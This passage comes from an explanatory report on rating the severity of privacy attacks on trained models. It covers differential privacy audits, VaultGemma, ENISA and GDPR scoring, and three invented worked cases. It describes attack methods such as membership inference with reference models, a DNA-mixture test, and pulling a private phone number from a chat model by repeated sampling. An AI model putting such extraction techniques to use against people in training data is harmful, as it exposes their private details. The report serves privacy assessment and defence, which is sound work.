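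The simplest audit uses an attack's measured results to solve the membership formula for a lower bound on ε. If an attack finds 4.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, as in the invented hospital report, ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. Using the unfavourable end of each confidence interval lowers this bound to about 3.0.

Audits used to require hundreds of training runs, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced a method that needs only one. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores the canaries and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, without guessing about the rest. If δ is 0, each guess has at most an e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1) probability of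 being right, which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. An auditor who got 800 of 1,000 guesses right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.2.

Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of 1.8 on an image classifier with a guaranteed ε of 4. The model may have leaked less than the guarantee allowed, or the audit may have missed some of the leak. A later audit suggests that missed leakage can explain much of such a gap. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a correctly trained classifier with a guaranteed ε of 8 and three versions with deliberate mistakes, whose developer would still have claimed 8. They used their own method, the one by Steinke and colleagues, and a later one by Mahloujifar and colleagues.

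| Implementation | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise calculated for half the real clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned share of records per batch | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The oldest method would have passed all three faulty models, and the method by Mahloujifar and colleagues would have passed one. The new method catches all three because it uses the canaries' full scores instead of reducing each to a yes-or-no guess. Unlike the older methods, it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which they closely did in these tests.

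All these figures come from auditors who could watch every step of training. An auditor who sees only the finished model measures far less leakage. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that, with a guaranteed ε of 8 and randomly chosen images as canaries, such audits measured an ε of about 0.15 for a model trained from scratch and 0.48 for one fine-tuned from a public model. Canaries designed to be easier to detect gave results several times higher. A low result from an audit of the finished model is therefore weak evidence that the model leaks little.

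The hospital can also audit a model that has no guarantee. If the model is already in use, it is too late to plant canaries, but *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method that works with existing members and non-members and corrects for other differences between the two groups.

### A language model trained with a guarantee

Google trained VaultGemma with a fairly strong differential privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10). According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. When Google prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, it continued none of them with the original text or a close variant. Earlier Gemma models without the guarantee all reproduced some training text.

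The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, which is the same size but has no guarantee, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and gives the average share of factual claims that were correct when the models wrote about science.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
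| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says VaultGemma's quality is about that of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

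### Protecting a sequence or a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

Suppose the same letter about a patient appears in seven sequences. Removing the patient's data then means removing seven units. Each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^2, so together they can change them by a factor of up to e^14, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee for the patient is therefore ε = 14, which sets no useful limit on membership inference. The model may leak very little about this patient, but the guarantee no longer shows that.

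A developer can avoid this by treating all of a person's records as one unit and limiting their combined influence. A hospital could do so fairly easily, since patient numbers link its records. Kulynych and colleagues say this is often infeasible for text from the internet, because sensitive details about one person can appear in many documents.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested how much repetition affects leakage. The researchers fine-tuned four small language models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between 1 and 50 times, then prompted each model with the text that came before an address or number. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 revealed 88% of those that appeared ten times. VaultGemma revealed 46% of those that appeared 50 times, because its differential privacy guarantee covers only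 the original training data, not data that a later developer adds.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5 per record, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded, even for details that appeared 50 times. Differential privacy gives no useful limit for details repeated that often, so the attacks on them did much worse than the guarantee allowed. Noor and colleagues caution that zero successes don't prove that extraction is impossible. They also tried ten random outputs per target, which would usually miss a detail that had a 1% chance of appearing in each output.

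The protection made the models much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2, from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2, and from 54% to 32% for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's final score is about what guessing among the three possible answers would produce.

Testers can check for leaks from repeated data without exposing anyone. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but plausible emails as canaries. Because the emails contain no private data, a tester can plant several copies of each to measure how much the model being tested leaks information that several records share.

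### Rating by the guarantee or by the best known attack

Dodd and colleagues favour measuring risk with the strongest known attack. They concede that attacks keep improving and that LiRA gets stronger with more reference models, but argue that using one strong attack makes audits reproducible and easy to interpret. Rating strictly by the upper limit is also impractical, because most models have no guarantee and nearly all of them would get the highest rating. Even where a guarantee exists, it may be of little use for predicting how well realistic attacks work. Noor and colleagues saw no clear difference between models trained with ε at 3, 5 and 8, although the highest possible true positive rate at 0.1% false positives rises from 2% to 15% and then to almost 100%.

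The case for rating by the guarantee is strongest when a model is about to leave its owner's control. Preen and Smith note that before a model leaves a secure research facility, its owners must show that it doesn't disclose information about the people in its training data. A failed attack can't show that. Preen and Smith add that the strongest attacks often take too many resources for facilities that have to screen many models, so the "best known attack" may be the best one the tester had the resources to run. Agrawal and colleagues measured 3.3, 4.7 or 6.7 for the correctly trained model in their audit, depending on the method, so a rating based on the attack alone would have changed with the method.

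The attack is a better basis than the guarantee for rating a reported finding, because severity describes what an attacker has been able to learn, but the guarantee is more useful for deciding whether that rating could rise. None of these sources combines the two into a severity rule, but a rater can record them side by side, with the unit of protection and the date of the test. If there is no guarantee, the rater should enter "none" for the upper limit, and the owner should repeat the test when a stronger attack appears.

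Suppose an attack finds 4% of the hospital's patients at a 0.1% false positive rate. If the model has a guarantee of ε = 4 per patient, no future attack can find more than about 5.5% at that rate, so the rating is close to final. With ε = 8, a better attack might find nearly everyone, which is a good reason to keep the weights private even if today's rating is low.

The two numbers can also be inconsistent. If the attack flags 60 of the 100 most exposed patients, and the false positive rate for those patients is also 0.1%, a guarantee of ε = 4 can't be correct. Unless the test is faulty, the hospital has found an error in its training code, and it should rate the finding as if the model had no guarantee.

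## Weighing the harm to the people in the data

Two attacks with the same true and false positive rates can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose one shows that a model was trained on a person's answers to a general household survey, and the other shows that a model was trained on a person's record from an HIV clinic. An outsider learns almost nothing from the first, because the survey sampled all kinds of people. The second reveals a diagnosis, even if the record the attacker submitted has no field for it.

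A label such as "confidential", which is where Microsoft's table starts, can be the same for both data sets. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, looks at the context as well. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), written with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities, gives a list of names and telephone numbers a different score depending on where it comes from:

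| Source of the list | Score | What it suggests about the people on it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket or restaurant | 1 | Nothing much |
| Seller of luxury cars or homes | 2 | They are wealthy |
| Online pharmacy for diabetes patients | 3 | They have diabetes |
| Secret police | 4 | They work undercover, so exposure could endanger them |

All four lists have the same two columns. A membership claim is like an entry on one of these lists, and its harm depends on what the people on the list have in common.

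### Finding one person in a pooled statistic

Genetics provides the best-known precedent. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture from many people, such as the traces on a surface that a crowd has touched. They looked at about 500,000 positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each one, they compared how common a variant was in the person (0%, 50% or 100%), in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

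Score at one position = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|

The score is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose 30% of the copies in the reference population have the variant, as do both of the person's copies. Adding this person to a mixture of 100 people would raise the expected share from 30% to 30.7%, so the score would be 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007. This score is no evidence by itself, because chance differences between groups of 100 people are typically several times larger. But over hundreds of thousands of positions, the chance differences largely cancel out, while the small shifts towards the person add up.

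In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the method identified every contributor and nobody else, even when each person supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' relatives. Simulations suggested that 50,000 positions would be enough to detect one person among 1,000.

The error rate is less certain than the perfect score implies. Homer and colleagues tested fewer than 50 non-members per mixture, and the same people were the reference population, which pulls their scores away from the mixture. The experiment therefore couldn't show that the false positive rate was low enough for an attacker to search a whole country.

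The finding still alarmed geneticists, because disease studies routinely published this kind of average, partly to hide individual participants. Anyone who had a participant's genome could now test whether that person was in the group with the disease.

### Why NIH reopened most of the data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2008 by moving these averages, called genomic summary results, from public databases to controlled access, which requires researchers to apply. Ten years later it reversed the decision for most studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explains that consultations had found large benefits for research and patient care and a low risk to privacy. Journals and other public databases had also continued to publish summary results.

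NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) adds that the attack works only for someone who already has the participant's genome. This is a sensible reason to lower the rating, but not to zero, because the attacker may still learn a diagnosis that the genome doesn't reveal.

NIH kept an exception for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatizing traits. A research institution can designate such a study as "sensitive", which keeps its averages under controlled access. The attack is the same whether or not a study is designated sensitive, so NIH in effect rates it by who the participants are. The relaxation looks likely to last, since a draft policy from December 2025 names genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls (NIH, 2025).

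Another reason for reopening the data was the lack of known victims. Green reports that NIH knew of no case of anyone using summary results to match a person to a study, apart from research meant to show it was possible. There also appears to be no documented case, outside research, of harm from membership or attribute inference against a trained model.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Attack queries can look like ordinary use, and a person denied insurance has no way of knowing that a model's answer played a part. But attackers may well have little use for these methods when they can buy personal data or trick someone into handing over a password. Either way, the lack of known cases bears on risk rather than severity.

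### What makes the same attack more harmful

Sensitivity is the most obvious factor, and the rater has to judge it by what the attacker learns rather than by the field the information came from. In ENISA's blood test examples, a laboratory's list of people who had routine tests scores 1, a list of people tested for a particular disease scores 3 even without the results, and the same list with the results scores 4.

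The number of people affected means little unless the rater also states how sure an attacker must be for a person to count. In the invented report on the hospital model, the attack flagged 400 patients. An attacker who knew only that they lived in the region would be about 29% sure that each was in the training data, while one who started from an even chance would be about 98% sure. If the threshold is 90%, no patients count as affected with the first attacker, and all 400 do with the second.

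Leaks also tend to be concentrated. Dodd and colleagues note that the training records models memorize and leak are often outliers. In a hospital, these may be patients with a rare disease or from a small ethnic group. Such patients are also easier for neighbours to recognize and may have more to fear from exposure. Ten exposed patients could be a negligible share of the training set but include everyone in the region with a certain condition.

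A false claim that someone is in the training data can harm them as much as a true one if people believe it. If someone tested a million residents of the region, the same attack would also wrongly flag about 990 people. If the model belonged to an HIV clinic, those people could be suspected of having HIV and would have trouble disproving it, because the clinic can't confirm who its patients are. They also couldn't have protected themselves by withholding their records. This harm is left out if less accurate attacks are always rated as less severe.

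The last factor is whether the harm is permanent. Nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The hospital can close an open folder, but it can't recall weights it has published. If the model is available only online, the hospital can withdraw it and train a new one, though attackers will still have any answers they saved.

NIH takes permanence seriously for generative models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a model trained on controlled genomic data, including its parameters, as a derivative of that data. Until NIH issues further guidance, researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The rule applies even if no attack on the model has ever worked. NIH is much stricter about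 these models than about averages from most of the same kinds of studies, which is reasonable because it is much harder to tell what a model has retained.

### ENISA's formula for data breaches

ENISA combines some of these factors into a score for the severity of a personal data breach, which it defines by the potential impact on individuals:

Severity = context × ease of identification + circumstances

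| Input | Values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 to 4 | Starts at 1 for simple data, 2 for behavioural, 3 for financial and 4 for sensitive data, then moves up or down with the circumstances of the people and the organization |
| Ease of identification | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | From extremely difficult to immediate |
| Circumstances | 0 to 2 | Up to 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and 0.5 for malicious intent |

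A score below 2 is Low, from 2 to just under 3 Medium, from 3 to just under 4 High, and 4 or more Very High. The number of people affected doesn't change the score, but ENISA advises adding a flag if it exceeds 100.

The table below applies the formula to an open folder and to three membership attacks. ENISA doesn't discuss membership attacks, so the context scores follow its closest examples. The circumstances score is 0.5 in every case, the value for exposure to an unknown number of people.

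| Case | Context | Ease of identification | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open folder of named patients and diagnoses | 4 | 1 | 4.5, Very High |
| Membership, supermarket customers | 1 | 1 | 1.5, Low |
| Membership, general hospital | 2 | 1 | 2.5, Medium |
| Membership, HIV clinic | 4 | 1 | 4.5, Very High |

Unlike CVSS and Microsoft's table, the formula separates the three membership attacks well. But it gives the attack on the HIV clinic the same score as the open folder, whether the attack's claims are right 51% or 99% of the time.

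This happens because ENISA assumes that somebody has, or could have, the data itself. Ease of identification measures how readily a person with the data could work out whom it describes. A membership attacker starts with a named person and tries to learn a fact about them. Identification is therefore always easy, so the input that should reduce the score for doubtful cases has no effect, and the formula has no other input for doubt about the fact.

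ENISA lets raters lower the context score when the organization is certain the data is inaccurate, as with a postal service's list of addresses where it couldn't deliver letters. A hospital usually knows how often an attack is wrong, but it can't tell from an average error rate whether a particular claim is false.

The severity formula would need to include a probability alongside the context score. One way is to multiply the context score by the relative gain in certainty, the measure Francis and Wagner use for attribute inference. For the HIV clinic, an attacker who goes from 1% to 29% sure has a relative gain of 0.28, so the severity would be 4 × 1 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 1.6, or Low. An attacker who goes from 50% to 98% sure has a relative gain of 0.95, so the severity would be 4.3, or Very High.

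This is only an illustration, because ENISA didn't design its bands for such a factor. The Low score would also leave out the 990 people under false suspicion. It is safer to leave the formula unchanged, treat the result as the harm to expect if people believe the claim, and report the probability separately.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has adapted ENISA's method in an advisory guide for incident responders, adding the three inputs instead of multiplying the first two. With ENISA's values, a sensitive record that is almost impossible to link to anyone would score at least 4.25 instead of 1. For a membership attack, the change adds only one point, since ease of identification is always 1. Two organizations that both say they follow ENISA may therefore produce scores that aren't comparable.

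### When a model itself counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, whether a finished model always falls outside the law. The answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) was no. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant":

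- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They also have to consider the cost and time involved, the extra information an attacker might have, and technological progress.

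Under this test, it is a weak defense to say that nobody copied a file. The EDPB says membership inference can happen in realistic scenarios, and recognizes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because it is statistically inferred. The likelihood must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. The model in the invented hospital report would probably fail the test because the attack flags 60 of the 100 most exposed patients.

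The EDPB also accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. It cautions that a model's resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It lists differential privacy among the techniques regulators should look for, but sets no maximum ε and no figure for "insignificant". It also doesn't explain how to treat an inference that works equally well for people outside the training data, as most of the warfarin attack did.

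The Opinion is about whether the GDPR applies to a model, not how severe a leak is. A minor leak could still bring the model under the law. A rater therefore shouldn't rate a leak High just because the model is "not anonymous", or call a model "anonymous" just because the leak was rated Low.

The EDPB expects national regulators, including France's CNIL, to take "utmost account" of the Opinion in their own investigations. The UK is outside this system, but Dodd and colleagues consider the true positive rate at a low false positive rate a suitable measure under both the ICO's 2025 guidance and EU law. A hospital could therefore probably use the same test results in the UK and the EU.

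A later court case complicates the question of whose point of view counts. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't tell from the comments alone who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the people who wrote the comments about this sharing.

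The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in EDPS v SRB that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). A recipient, such as Deloitte in this case, may be unable to identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform those people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

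The ruling concerned comments rather than models, and it applied a data protection law for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR. By analogy, a company that receives the hospital's weights could argue that it can't identify any patient and so holds no personal data. The argument would be weaker for a membership attack, where the attacker already knows who the person is. The hospital could hardly use the argument, because it has the original records.

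The GDPR's definition of personal data may still change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament. In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the current definition is still the one to use.

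### Whether a successful attack is a notifiable breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorized disclosure of personal data or access to it. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, an organization has to notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and it also has to tell the people affected if a high risk is likely. European guidance treats damage as likely when a breach involves health data. The hospital would therefore find it hard to justify staying silent about a successful attack on its model, if such an attack is a breach at all.

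Whether a successful attack counts as a breach is unsettled. The EDPB accepts that inferences from a model can be personal data, and an outsider who infers that somebody was a patient has learned something the hospital never authorized them to know, which favours calling it a breach. But the attacker may have used a public interface as the hospital intended, without getting past any security measure. The EDPB's Opinion doesn't resolve this, because Ireland's regulator didn't ask about breach notification.

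Whether a leak counts as a breach probably depends more on the circumstances than on the type of attack. If the hospital's own staff find the leak in a test, they have found a weakness, but no unauthorized person has learned anything. The case for a breach is stronger if an outside researcher tests the attack on real patients, even with good intentions, and strongest if somebody publishes a list of names. The hospital may then have to act even if some of the names are wrong, because the list also harms the people it correctly identifies.

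The notification form fits these cases poorly. The EDPB (2026) template has separate sections for the number of people and the number of data records concerned. After a membership attack, the hospital could enter 400 people, but no records were copied. The hospital would have to explain the difference in the sections on the nature of the breach and its likely consequences, giving the confidence level for the 400 and an estimate of how many other people the attack would wrongly flag.

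The rules on reporting may change along with the definition, because the Digital Omnibus also includes a new approach to reporting data incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Until lawmakers or a court settle the matter, an organization that decides not to notify should record its reasons and the test results. The EDPB warns that a developer who can't document effective measures to make a model anonymous may breach the GDPR's accountability rules, whatever the outcome of any attack.

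## Assigning a rating, with three worked cases

No standards body appears to have published a rule for turning an inference attack's error rates, baseline and harm into one severity rating. The eight steps below combine the research and schemes discussed so far, and no organization has adopted them.

1. Name what the attacker infers and about whom. "Attendance at an addiction clinic, for named residents" is usable. "Membership inference" is not.
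2. Check whether the result is already a disclosure. If the sensitive fields are exact and the attacker can recognize a correct output at an affordable cost, treat the finding as if somebody had copied the data.
3. Fix the baseline, meaning what the same attacker could guess without the model.
4. State how sure the attacker can be. Give the true and false positive rates, the prior, the resulting probability and its interval, with separate figures for the most exposed people.
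5. Note any upper limit, such as a differential privacy guarantee, and the unit it protects. If there isn't one, write "none".
6. Weigh the harm to a person if others believe the claim. Leave the claim's probability out of this step.
7. Choose a band from the table below.
8. Publish the inputs beside the band.

The tester sets the baseline before seeing the results because they could otherwise pick a flattering comparison. The rater keeps harm and probability separate until step 7 so that they count uncertainty only once.

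| How likely a claim is to be true | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurable gain over the baseline | None | None | None |
| Below 50% | Low | Low | Medium |
| 50% to 90% | Low | Medium | High |
| Above 90%, or the attacker can check it | Medium | High | Critical |

Minor harm is a nuisance that the person can undo, such as unwanted calls. Moderate harm means losing money or work. Severe harm means lasting stigma or physical danger. The 50% and 90% cut-offs are judgements. Above 50%, a claim is more likely true than false, and above 90%, an attacker who acts on it will rarely be wrong. An organization can choose other cut-offs if it does so before it has a finding to rate. Severe harm is rated Medium even below 50% because a short list of suspects is useful to a blackmailer and damaging to the people wrongly on it.

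The number of people affected doesn't change the band. As in ENISA's method, the rater reports it separately.

### What a guess is worth to the attacker

Steps 3 and 4 have a theoretical footing in quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about a secret input. In 2012 Mário Alvim and colleagues added the idea of a gain function, which states what each possible guess is worth to the attacker for each possible truth. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, describe the attacker as starting with a prior and updating it after seeing an output. The calculation has three parts:

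Gain without the model = expected value of the best guess from the prior alone

Gain with the model = expected value of the best guess after each possible answer, averaged over the answers

Leakage = gain with the model compared with gain without it

Suppose 20 of 100 residents are patients at a clinic, and the clinic's model gives high confidence for 12 of the 20 patients and for 8 of the other 80 residents. A neighbour guesses whether each resident is a patient and scores one point for each correct guess. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same gain function for membership. Without the model, the neighbour does best by guessing "not a patient" every time, which scores 80. With the model, the neighbour guesses "patient" for the 20 high-confidence residents and "not a patient" for the rest, which scores 12 + 72 = 84.

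A blackmailer values the same answers differently. Threatening a patient earns 10 points, threatening anyone else loses 5, and doing nothing earns 0. Without the model, threatening all 100 residents would score 20 × 10 − 80 × 5 = −200, and threatening some at random would also lose points on average, so the blackmailer does nothing. With the model, threatening the 20 high-confidence residents scores 12 × 10 − 8 × 5 = 80, so the model makes blackmail worthwhile even though it barely helps the neighbour.

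The comparison can be a difference or a ratio. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call these additive and multiplicative leakage in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. The neighbour's gain rises by 4 points, or by a factor of 1.05. The blackmailer's rises by 80 points from zero, so the ratio is undefined. Ratios also make a rise from 0.01% to 1% look bigger than one from 5% to 80%. If the rater reports both probabilities, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

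Harm has its own step because a gain function describes the attacker's profit, which can differ greatly from the victim's loss. Someone who posts a diagnosis out of spite may gain almost nothing while the patient loses a job.

### How a low average can hide one exposed person

The expected gain is an average over many people, so it can look harmless even when one of them has no privacy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence, "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. The developer can make the average leak as small as they like by adding more people to the test, but that one person is still exposed.

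The researchers found a milder version of the same thing in ordinary models. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to calculate LiRA's error rates for each photograph separately. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack found 4% of members overall but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph. Even among the 500 most exposed photographs, it found only 63% of members. Many of the worst cases had the wrong label or showed something odd, such as a boat on land. In a clinic, the equivalent might be a patient with a miscoded treatment.

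Training 20,000 models to rate one finding is impractical. The researchers came close to the worst-case result with 64 models by planting 500 mislabelled photographs in the training data and measuring the attack only on those. A clinic could do the same with invented patient records, although the most revealing kind of record to plant depends on the model and its defences.

An average over the model's answers can mislead too. Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems that each hide one of three equally likely secrets. Both raise the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from one in three to two in three. Every output of the first system leaves the attacker two-thirds sure, but the second has an output that appears a sixth of the time and identifies the secret with certainty. Saeidian and colleagues warn that an average guarantee may not be enough in healthcare, and *An Operational Approach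 to Information Leakage* (2018) likewise recommends using the maximum rather than the average for an individual's medical data.

A rating based only on the maximum would be too strict, because an output that appears once in a billion queries could decide it. Saeidian and colleagues address this with a guarantee that leakage stays below a limit except with a small, stated probability. For the same reason, step 4 requires both the usual figure and the figure for the most exposed people.

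Average-case and worst-case measures can conflict, but *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) proves that when the secret and the output each have only two possible values, a system that is safer by every worst-case measure is also safer by every average one. This result applies to a yes-or-no answer about one patient's membership, but not to a confidence score, which has many possible values.

### A clinic's patients

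All three of the following cases are invented.

A clinic that treats addiction trains a model on the blood results of 20,000 patients and puts it online without a login. The model returns confidence scores. An attacker has a stolen laboratory database with blood results for 400,000 residents, including all the patients, so the attacker's prior that any given resident is in the training data is 5%.

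The attacker infers that a named resident attended the clinic. Only the clinic can confirm this, so the inference is not a disclosure. A classifier given the blood results but not the model picks out patients no better than chance, so the baseline stays at 5%. The attack has a true positive rate of 8% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 1,600 patients and 380 other residents, so the probability that a flagged person is a patient is 1,600 ÷ 1,980, or about 81%.

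The attack flagged 20 of the 20,000 residents the tester checked who had never attended the clinic, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.15%, which puts the probability between 73% and 87%. The model has no differential privacy guarantee, so the upper limit is recorded as "none". Being known as an addiction patient can cause lasting stigma, and the band is High.

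The interval doesn't affect the band, but the prior does. With a database of 4 million residents, the prior would be 0.5% and the attack would flag 3,980 non-patients alongside the 1,600 patients, lowering the probability to 29% and the band to Medium. An employer who was already 50% sure that an employee was a patient would be 99% sure after the attack flagged that employee, which gives Critical. A rater could defend Critical as the reasonable worst case, but much of the employer's certainty came from sources other than the attack. High fits the attacker who can expose 1,600 people, and the published inputs should mention the employer case.

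CVSS 3.1 gives a lower rating. Training reference models takes preparation, so attack complexity is High, and the score is 3.7 (Low) if the confidentiality impact is Low or 5.9 (Medium) if it is High. Neither score directly reflects the stigma, because CVSS defines confidentiality impact in terms of serious impact on the component. The finding is Moderate under Microsoft's table, the highest rating it gives membership inference. If the researcher had described the same attack as inferring a health attribute, a rater might have chosen Important, which is one level higher.

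If somebody later publishes a list of supposed patients, the clinic should stop using the 81%. Soares and colleagues give an example in which the true answer to a query is "no", but random noise changes it to "yes", leaving the attacker two-thirds sure of something false. They argue that a measure for a single event should separate the attacker's belief from the best available knowledge of the truth. The clinic has that knowledge, so it can count how many names on the list are right and respond to what the model actually revealed. The severity rating doesn't provide this because it covers everything the model might reveal.

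### A recovered face

A company's entry system uses a face recognition model trained on staff photographs. The model is reachable online and returns precise confidence scores. An attacker starts with an employee's name and recovers a face using tens of thousands of queries. Judges who see it beside five photographs pick the right person 60% of the time, against 20% by chance.

The attacker infers a likeness of a named employee, which is not a disclosure because it matches no photograph on file. The 20% baseline holds only if the five people share the visible traits an attacker could guess. If the name suggests a woman and only two of the five are women, someone who never saw the recovered face would be right about half the time. In this case, the company chose decoys of the same sex as the employee and of similar age.

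With 200 judgements, the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%, or wider if the judgements concern only a few faces. The 60% also applies only to a choice among five people, but the band would be Low even below 50%, and has no upper limit, because anyone who visits the office can see these faces. If the faces were those of undercover police officers, the harm would be severe and the same 60% would be rated High.

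Low is the better CVSS rating for confidentiality, because a rise from 20% to 60% is a real gain. A rater might choose None because no photograph leaked, but that would imply there is no vulnerability, since NIST notes that a flaw without any impact shouldn't have a CVE record. With complexity rated High because the attack needs many queries, the score is 3.7, or Low. This agrees with the procedure only by coincidence, because the police officers' case would also score 3.7 unless the rater changed confidentiality to High. Even then, it would score only 5.9.

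Microsoft's table produces the largest disagreement. The better reading is that it has no row for this finding, because a likeness is not the "sufficiently accurate copy" of a record that Microsoft's example requires. But a rater who treats the face as a reconstruction would rate the finding Important if the staff photographs are confidential.

### A phone number in a chat model

A researcher asks a public chat model for a private individual's phone number. The correct number, which no web search finds, appears in one in every 1,000 samples. Most of the other outputs are refusals, and a few contain made-up numbers, each of which appears less often than the real one.

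This result passes the tests for a disclosure. The number is exact, and an attacker can confirm it by counting how often it repeats or by calling it. The attacker needs 693 samples for an even chance of seeing the number, and a script can collect those cheaply if the service allows that many. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because an attacker who knew the area code and guessed the other seven digits would be right once in 10 million attempts.

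The 0.1% measures how much effort the attack takes, not the attacker's doubt about the result. An organization with its own rules for leaked contact details should apply them. Otherwise, the last row of the table gives Medium, since the person can change their number. If the person were hiding from a violent former partner, the rating would be Critical. One confirmed number counts as one affected person, but the developer should test other names before assuming that no one else is affected.

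Under CVSS, Low attack complexity is reasonable because the attack needs only repetition. With a Low confidentiality impact, the score is 5.3, or Medium. A rater who considered the loss serious enough for a High impact would get 7.5.

Microsoft's rules allow four outcomes. A rater who looks only at the 0.1% might decide that the attack isn't accurate enough to count as a vulnerability. If the rater accepts it as a reconstruction, the rating is Important for confidential training data, Moderate for general data and Low for public data. A developer that collected its text from the web may well have classified all of it as public, including a page that somebody posted by mistake and later removed.

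| Case | Procedure | CVSS 3.1 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients | High | 3.7 (Low) or 5.9 (Medium) | Moderate |
| Recovered face | Low | 0 (None) or 3.7 (Low) | Important, or no applicable row |
| Phone number | Medium | 5.3 (Medium) or 7.5 (High) | Important, Moderate, Low, or not a vulnerability |

The harm grade is the procedure's weak point. Two careful people could disagree about whether a leaked phone number is a minor harm, and their answers would change the band. They would at least be disagreeing openly about harm, rather than about what "confidentiality" means.

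### Common scoring errors

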